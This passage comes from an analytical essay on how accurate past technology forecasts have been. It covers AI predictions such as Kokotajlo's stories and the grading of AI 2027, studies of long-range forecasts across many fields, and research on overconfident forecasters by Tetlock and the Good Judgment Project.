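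Gizmodo reports that Musk gave a 100% chance of AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the event is more than 95% likely.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more careful prediction in January 2025, when he wrote that the year might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, but Altman only wrote "may", so his claim couldn't fail. Programmers took up agents quickly in 2025, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September. It is much less clear whether agents changed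 what companies produced.

### Kokotajlo's story of the years to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| In the 2021 story | What happened |
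|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs in 2023, when one model costs over $100 million to train | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| The US and China fight over chips in 2024 | US chip controls began in 2022 |
| In 2025, developers gain more from letting models work for longer, in teams, than from making them bigger | Broadly right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | More than a billion people use AI |
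| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political worlds | Not on that scale |
| Language models become agents by training on games such as Diplomacy | Companies trained them on coding, maths and web research |
| No self-driving cars | Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen American cities |

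Kokotajlo's most impressive success was getting the order of events right. He foresaw that systems trained to predict text would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would then combine them into teams of agents. He says he did this by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

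Kokotajlo's errors went in both directions. The chip controls came after about 14 months instead of the three years he predicted, a timing ratio of about 0.4, while the new chip factories came later than he predicted. He counts his forecast of no self-driving cars as evidence that he isn't generally too optimistic, but that forecast was probably too pessimistic.

This record is much better than Simon's, but it's hard to quantify. Nobody has split the story into statements and graded them all, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil's book. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to most of it, and he and Collier chose which parts to discuss. Collier went back to the story only because its author had become well known. Other people in 2021 also wrote stories about 2026, and few interviewers go back to the ones that were wrong.

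### How closely has AI followed *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) used the same method to tell a more dramatic story. In its scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and far more intelligent than people by the end of that year. The story includes many numbers, which the authors have been checking.

Pace is the speed of real progress as a fraction of the speed in the scenario. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, and dividing two by six gives a pace of about a third. The timing ratio in this example is 3, and for any milestone that AI has reached, pace is the inverse of that ratio.

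AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%, as of early 2026.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly ahead |
| A company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
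| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 of the pace | On pace or behind |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rises through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start | Behind |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably none bigger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 | Probably behind |

The time horizon prediction has two grades because the authors published a graph with an error in it. AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model should have produced. It is fair to judge their record by the published graph, but the corrected curve is more useful for judging how fast AI is moving.

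The 65% also depends on how the authors averaged their results. Seven of the 15 predictions they graded were about computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors averaged within categories first, so that computing would count only once, and got between 58% and 66%. They chose the method that made their scenario look less accurate, which is reassuring. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts still thought the figure gave too much weight to benchmarks and data centres.

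The 17% grade for research speed-up may be too harsh. AI Futures Project blames a mistaken starting point, and told a reader that this "arguably" makes the grade unfair. It wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, so it overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose it thought that AI had sped up research by a factor of 1.10 and would reach 1.30 a year later, while the true figures were 1.00 and 1.15. The speed-up then grew by 0.15 instead of the expected 0.20, which is 75% of the predicted pace. But the predicted curve reached 1.15 after only three months, so the grading method gives a pace of 25%.

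Dividing the time remaining in the scenario by the pace of progress relative to it gives a revised date. In the scenario, AI begins to improve itself rapidly at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and this period ends by the end of the year, after 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these figures become 32 and 51 months, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate to about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%. Some of the increase may have occurred because they dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was poor. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the opinion survey they had chosen to measure it. They also judged their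 section on mid-2026 to be mostly wrong. In it, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

Then one of the slow items moved ahead of the scenario. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. The scenario reaches that level five months later, so on this measure, which they think matters more than the others, events have moved about 1.3 times as fast as the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised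 if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But if the central estimate is right, forecasters known for expecting fast progress were too confident that AI would advance more slowly. In the same update, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 25%, and the median is 2029. With a forecast like this, a scenario set in the most likely year will usually turn out to be too early. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030, compared with March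 2027 in the scenario, which implies that he expected progress at no more than 40% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 65 to 75% is slower than the scenario's but faster than he expected.

Outsiders have come to other conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario, but noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. In 2026 an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The hit rate is 51% of all 53, 61% without the untestable ones, or 87% without the "emerging" ones too. The tracker's owner thinks that predictions about security are running early and that most of those about AI's abilities are running late, which is hard to reconcile with only four being rated as behind. In the scenario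 an AI becomes very good at hacking in early 2027, and Anthropic reported something similar in April 2026.

### Why Todd and the AI Forecast Ledger disagree

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the one group that was mostly too optimistic, though "only a little". His rule of thumb is that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will happen in six to 18 months.

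That is a timing ratio of between 1 and 3, so the leaders' errors are not much smaller than Simon's relative to the length of the forecast. They look small because the deadlines are short. At a ratio of 3, a six-month forecast is one year late and a twenty-year forecast is forty years late. Amodei's claim about code fits the rule if we count only Anthropic's code.

Todd compares each forecast with the latest result, question by question. Many of the numbers come from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He doesn't calculate an overall score for each group, and the leaders' public statements are much harder to check against results than the panel's answers. Todd too underestimated progress on a programming benchmark. He forecast 23% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. He also forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of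 2026, which seemed on track in October. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach a yearly revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in maths. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

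Todd has a stake in this comparison. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, so finding that the hype was nearly right helps his case. He does list his own mistakes in detail, and most of his numbers come from published data. The timing is a bigger problem, because he graded several forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, before they came due. Progress may therefore turn out to be faster than his comparison suggests.

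The AI Forecast Ledger gives nearly the opposite picture. By September 2026 it had graded five of its 11 claims and found that only one had come true. The four that failed were by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. The successful claim was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the Ledger credits to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had never said this was likely. In a bet against the researcher Paul Christiano, he put the chance at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at 8%.

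The Ledger's editors collect the "loudest public predictions" about AI, and a prediction is usually loud because its date is early. Suppose 100 people predict the year of some breakthrough, five for each year from 2026 to 2045, and journalists quote only the ten earliest predictions, for 2026 and 2027. If the breakthrough comes in 2030, all ten are too early, and a ledger of them would accurately show a hit rate of zero. But 75 of the 100 people named a date after 2030, so an equally accurate survey of everyone would show that most had expected slower progress.

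Deadlines add to the effect, because the boldest predictions come due first. All five of the Ledger's settled claims were due by 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is a decade away is still pending.

Company leaders are a selected group too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Armstrong and Sotala, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about today's methods are more likely to work at the companies that use them. If so, their optimism came before their jobs and isn't only marketing.

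A fairer record would include every forecast a person or group made, with fixed deadlines. The annual State of AI Report (2026) comes close. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade all of them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

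| Topic (reports of 2018 to 2024) | Predictions graded | Accuracy, partial hits counted as half |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and products | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The authors grade their own predictions and did not attach probabilities to them, so we can't tell from these figures whether they were overconfident. Many of the predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular company deal falling through, so getting half right may be quite good. Very few of the predictions were about geopolitics or investment.

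The State of AI Report describes timing as the most common fault in its predictions. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, about four times as long as predicted. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. That was also a miss after a year, but it later came true.

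Neither selection problem explains everything. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Five settled claims on one ledger, several of them about the same kind of AI, can't show how often bold predictions fail.

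## Which kinds of question draw predictions that are too early or too late?

Several groups of researchers have graded whole books and reports of forecasts across many fields, because you can't tell from a few famous claims whether the forecasters were bold or the questions were hard. They agree that forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts about most other technologies. Their results differ much more on how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead, partly because they use different criteria for a correct forecast.

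### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of eight people to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning "not yet". He counted a forecast as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

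Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. The panel's favourites included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcast by satellite straight to homes. Its least favourite was human hibernation lasting months or years.

Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume this would continue. But travel had been getting faster for a century too, and that trend stopped. The economist John Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one area where they would have expected too little.

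The grading also favours fast-moving fields, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 can be wrong only by being too early. If Kahn and Wiener were equally optimistic about every field, they would score best in the one that moved fastest, even if their sense of timing was no better there.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers whether they meant that nine in ten would come true. Kahn and Wiener also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. In odds, that implies chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have put each innovation on the main list above 83%. If they gave each a 90% chance, with 45 of the 100 coming true, their Brier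 score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

The futurist Andy Hines, who had been collecting accuracy rates of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, described Albright's result as cold water in the face.

### Weapons forecast for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much better record in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them. A statement counted as true if, in any technologically advanced country, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

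Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.94. Forecasts about weapons that hit a visible target, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 0.50. Overall, the 38 statements about information averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

These rules are generous, because one prototype anywhere is enough and an early arrival is not penalized. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the Army's research laboratory, also had an interest in showing that such forecasts can guide research spending. They acknowledge that nobody counted the technologies that arrived without being on the list, a limitation they call "far more profound." Grading only predictions that something will happen leaves out errors of pessimism.

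They also describe a study that avoids this problem. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and the other nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

### Counting early and late arrivals as misses

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Under this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were.

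The gap between Fye and colleagues' 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% comes largely from their different rules for counting a success. If someone in 1995 forecast a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their window for it opens in mid-2012.

Of nine characteristics that Fye and colleagues tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used numerical methods rather than judgement, and when they covered shorter periods. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, which suggests that one-sided grading doesn't fully explain why computing forecasts do better.

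The same team later checked 1,055 forecasts for the US Defense Department. Extending a numerical trend again worked best, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. For that study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435. The table leaves out 12 extreme errors and two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

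| Method | Forecasts | Event happened at some point | Happened within 30% of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 33% | 17% |
| Random guess | | | 21% |

Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the experts' 17% is below the 21% for guessing. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. With only 58 forecasts, 17% isn't significantly worse than 21%, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

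Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods at predicting when. In the later data, experts did worst on both. The comparison isn't fair to experts, though, because all but one of their forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, which covered inventions. Half the successful forecasts from numerical trends came from a single NASA report. Without it, the success rate for numerical trends falls to about 37%, the same as for models.

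By subject, forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%. Technology, at 37%, was close to population, at 41%.

Mullins found that forecasts did not succeed less often as they reached further ahead. Forecasts ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those 11 to 20 years ahead 33%, and longer ones 37%. But the window in which a forecast counts as correct widens from seven years for a ten-year forecast to 19 years for a thirty-year one, so long forecasts are easier to get right by luck. In her model of guessing, a random date would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses would, and the longest ones only slightly more often.

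### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. It uses the Delphi method, in which respondents answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This tends to pull their answers towards the middle. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how expert panels graded the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys, the last from around 1992. About 70% had at least partly come true. Information and communication technology had one of the highest shares of topics that had fully come true, while transport and energy did badly.

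Most of that 70% consists of forecasts that came only partly true. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the surveys about twenty years after each was conducted. By then, 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come true, but only 10% of the fifth's. Including topics that had partly come true raises the figures to 64% and 68%. The later experts therefore did much worse than the earlier ones if only full successes count, but slightly better if partial successes count too.

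The panels also recorded why topics had failed. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and cost mattered most for energy, transport and construction. In communications, a rival technology had often taken over. The experts had expected a worldwide digital telephone network called ISDN by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. They were better at predicting the service than the equipment, since every survey had foreseen that people would use such a network for things like booking hotels and buying goods.

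The surveys' predictions were too early for some technologies and too late for others. Each survey gave a later date than the last for a treatment that stops cancer spreading. The date was 2007 in the fifth survey, while the ninth, from 2009 to 2010, gave 2023 for the technique and 2032 for general use. In the sixth survey, just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts expected farm animals to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Yokoo points out that a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. The panels didn't compare predicted with actual years, because it was often hard to say when a technology had arrived, so nobody can calculate timing ratios for the surveys as a whole.

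### Why Muehlhauser distrusts these comparisons

Muehlhauser gives several reasons besides vague wording and missing probabilities why we can learn little from old long-range forecasts. Usually nobody recorded what an ordinary informed person would have predicted at the time, so we can't tell hard questions from easy ones. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work. No study assigned methods to forecasters at random, so a method may look good only because people used it on easy questions. He also finds the random-guess models of Fye and Mullins unconvincing. Mullins's model picks a year at random from a 59-year span, and a different span would give a different result.

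In Mullins's data, vague wording can make a forecast look wrong when it has only been misread. One 1964 RAND forecast was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the database lists the forecast as 42 years too late. Mullins removed that case as an outlier, but several similar ones came from the same report. When events forecast by experts did happen, they came six years before the predicted date on average, and some of that apparent pessimism probably comes from misreading the forecasts.

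One commenter on Muehlhauser's article objected that the question of whether long-range forecasting is feasible is too general, because the answer depends on what is being forecast. The comparison between fields holds up better than the comparison between methods, since four collections with different forecasters and graders all put computing at or near the top for accuracy. But all four cover the same decades of falling chip prices, so they are closer to one long success than to four separate ones.

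### Small units and large plants

The modularity hypothesis offers a more physical reason why some fields move faster. Like Flyvbjerg's account of large projects, it favours many small, identical units over large ones built to order, but here the expected advantage is that the technology improves faster. In 2020 Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt sorted energy technologies by how complex their designs are and how much each unit must be adapted to its site or user. Solar panels were at one end, nuclear plants at the other and wind turbines in between.

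Repetition explains much of the effect. An industry that has built 100 reactors has doubled its cumulative output fewer than seven times. A one-gigawatt solar farm alone needs about 2.5 million panels, or 21 doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, reactors would become 77% cheaper and panels 99% cheaper. A factory can also test a new panel in weeks, whereas a power company may wait a decade to learn from a new reactor.

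Sievert and colleagues' method predicts cost declines from these traits. Geothermal power is a harder test of the method than solar or wind because it had no reliable long-run cost data in 2020. Schmidt and two colleagues compiled costs for 206 geothermal plants in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Costs rose by about 20% (uncertainty range 3% to 41%) with each doubling of world capacity. By one estimate, solar costs fell by 34% per doubling.

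In interviews about geothermal power, 51 experts said that rock differs from site to site, drilling crews learn by experience that is hard to pass on, and developers used the best sites first. Local learning did lower costs in the United States, by 18% per doubling of cumulative experience, but costs rose by 36% per doubling in Indonesia and 53% in New Zealand. In 2024 the IEA used expert opinion to project that geothermal costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035. The plant data suggest that this projection is much too optimistic, although newer drilling methods may do better.

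Forecasts of how widely people will adopt small technologies have instead been too low. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (Zielonka and Trutnevyte, 2025) tested growth models on past data from 39 countries. Solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars tended to spread faster than the models' median projections for 2017 to 2022. Wind came close to the median and biogas fell short. All five count as small-unit technologies in the study, so unit size alone can't explain the differences. Biogas plants depend on local supplies of waste and crops, which fits the idea that customisation slows growth.

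Modularity helps to predict how fast a working technology will get cheaper, but it is little help in predicting when a technology will first work. Virtual reality headsets and cars are both small and mass-produced, but that did not help people who forecast convincing virtual worlds by 2019 or driverless cars by 2021.

### Is Amara's saying true?

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is credited with saying that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this were generally true, short-term forecasts would have timing ratios above 1 and long-term forecasts would have ratios below 1.

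A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. Suppose people expect a new product to gain 10 million users every year, while the real number starts at 1 million and doubles annually. After three years, they expect 30 million users, but there are 8 million. The real number passes the expected one just before the six-year mark, and after ten years there are about 1 billion users instead of the expected 100 million.

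Mullins's data come closest to testing the saying directly, though they cover only forecasts of ten years or more. She plotted how early or late each event came against the length of the forecast. The errors centred near zero and showed no trend, whereas the saying implies that events should come increasingly earlier than predicted as forecasts get longer. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

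Censoring distorts both results, because only 236 of the 423 events in Mullins's sample had happened. Some of the rest concerned quantities such as growth rates, but others were technologies that never arrived, and including those would make the average more optimistic and move it further from the saying.

Individual cases more often fit only one half of the saying that people overestimate technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasters underestimated solar power in both the short and the long run. In the 1970s, official forecasters overestimated nuclear capacity 25 years ahead by about a factor of ten, and Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones. Driverless taxis fit the saying best, since executives expected them too early and Brooks expected them too late, but these errors came from different people.

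The saying also doesn't specify how long the short run is, so a supporter can explain a missed date as the short run and a later success as the long run. People rarely apply it to technologies that have not arrived, such as human hibernation, which makes it easier to believe.

### Seven types of question

Whether a prediction is too early or too late depends heavily on what it predicts. Forecasters can often predict a cost or a test score by extending a trend line. But a product needs every part to work reliably, wide use requires buyers and often regulatory approval, and social effects require organisations to change how they work. Any of these steps can take longer than expected, which makes the prediction too early.

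In the table, "too late" means that events happened sooner than forecast. Most of the benchmark and revenue cases come from surveys of people following AI during a few years of fast progress, while most of the product dates come from executives, so some of the contrast may reflect who made the forecasts more than the kind of question.

| The question concerns | Usual error | Cases | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
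| A measured trend | Too late for small, mass-produced goods | Solar installations, wind costs, battery prices | Too hopeful about nuclear costs and life expectancy |
| A benchmark score | Too late | Competition maths in 2022, hard programming problems in 2025 | Software fixing in 2025 (88% forecast, 80.9% achieved) |
| Revenue | Too late | AI companies in 2025 ($16bn forecast, $30.4bn achieved) | Todd's $225bn forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high |
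| A first demonstration | No consistent direction | Too late: a Millennium Prize problem, cloning from body cells | Too early: a computer chess champion, energy gain from fusion |
| A working product | Too early | Driverless cars, fusion plants, SpaceX's Starship | Too late: Brooks's date for a taxi that goes anywhere in part of a city |
| Wide use | Too early | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021, nuclear capacity in 2000 | Too late: solar power, people talking to chatbots |
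| A social effect | Too early | Radiologists losing their jobs, the end of private car ownership, public alarm about AI in 2025 | Too late: American controls on chip exports |

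## Which forecasters tend to be overconfident?

Psychologists have found several traits that go with overconfidence or inaccuracy, but nearly all their tests used political and economic forecasts, which come due quickly and in large numbers. Forecasts of technology dates are much harder to test, partly because, as Muehlhauser found, old long-range forecasts rarely included probabilities. For most of these traits, the idea that they matter for techno-optimists rests on an analogy with political and economic forecasters.

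### Hedgehogs and foxes

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the best-known study of expert forecasters. From the mid-1980s he asked about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to forecast political and economic events, and he graded about 28,000 of their predictions for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold steady or gain at the next election. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that each expert divided ten points among the answers, and that the experts barely beat someone who gave every answer an equal chance.

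The experts Philip Tetlock studied were overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

Among the forecasters Tetlock studied, politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. He called the two styles "fox" and "hedgehog", after an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory and often call things certain or impossible. Foxes combine several explanations and often say "however". In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that foxes did modestly better than random guessing and hedgehogs clearly did worse.

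*Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review by LeCompte, reports that hedgehogs, experts who interpret events through one big idea, were especially weak on longer forecasts (up to about five years) in their own field. They also gave more forecasts of 0% or 100%, and their misses outweighed their bold successes even when those successes earned any reasonable bonus. Moderates forecast better than people at either end of several scales, including one from optimist to pessimist. Experts in general expected too much change, and hedgehogs expected the most. In technology, that tendency would produce dates that are too early.

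Tetlock also checked whether experts learned from their mistakes. He used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to calculate how far their confidence should have moved after each outcome. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. If a miss should have cut confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance, so one success could raise their confidence about as much as four similar misses lowered it. One excuse Tetlock heard was that the forecast was right but the timing was off, which is similar to Kurzweil's defence of his "essentially correct" predictions.

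The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", where "chimps" means random guessers. Tetlock left out questions that any specialist would find obvious, on which specialists do far better than chance. He also sorted the possible answers into sensible categories, which helps anyone who is guessing. This is a good objection to the claim that experts are hardly better than chance. It weakens the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs much less, because both groups answered the same kinds of questions.

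John Cochrane, a finance professor, defended hedgehogs in the Cato Unbound exchange. He thinks a few firm principles work best for conditional forecasts, such as what a tax rise would do, and cites Milton Friedman's 1968 warning that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down. Gardner and Tetlock replied that conditional forecasts are hard to grade, because a forecaster can always say that the condition was never quite met. Carmakers and fusion scientists can say the same when their dates depend on funding or on progress continuing at its current rate. Gardner and Tetlock saw more merit in the argument that hedgehogs make a large share of the rare, spectacular correct forecasts but also raise many false alarms.

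The closest evidence for technology is Luu's review of futurists, in which the poor predictors relied on one or two big ideas. But Luu didn't measure thinking style separately from results, so he may have noticed the reliance on big ideas because the predictions had failed.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues won it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed 743 people who took part in both of the tournament's first two years. These participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date.

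On Brier's original scale, where 2 is the worst score, a forecaster who spread the probability evenly across the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the best stayed well ahead for the remaining 174, which is too long for luck to explain the gap.

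The table shows how strongly each trait went with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Trait | How the researchers measured it | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | Forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | Random assignment | 0.30 |
| Taking time over a question | Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | Four short tests combined | 0.22 |
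| Political knowledge | Two true-or-false tests combined | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | Random assignment | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | Seven-item questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Thinking like a fox | One question about oneself | 0.09 |

Tetlock's book gives reason to expect a stronger result for foxes. Mellers and colleagues report that the open-mindedness result is statistically significant and the fox result is not, though the two are almost the same size. A single self-report question is a crude measure, and some hedgehogs probably describe themselves as foxes.

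Frequent revision is less useful for long-range forecasts than its correlation with accuracy suggests. In the study by Mellers and colleagues, questions stayed open for 109 days on average, so people who kept revising could use news that arrived close to the deadline. When the researchers graded only each person's first forecast, people who revised often no longer had an advantage. An author who predicts a date twenty years away has to rely on the first forecast.

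The results for teams and training are the most trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. The training taught people to start from similar past cases, extend past trends and average several estimates, much like reference class forecasting.

Each year the project moved the top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a paper from the same project, reports that they kept their high accuracy two years in a row, although some would be expected to slip back towards the average. It attributes this to their ability and motivation and to the stimulating teams they worked in.

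*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* covers thousands of participants over three years and reports that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, so in general they were not very overconfident. They were much better calibrated than the experts whose 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time, but the people, the questions and the amount of feedback all differed, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap.

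### Forecasts 25 years ahead

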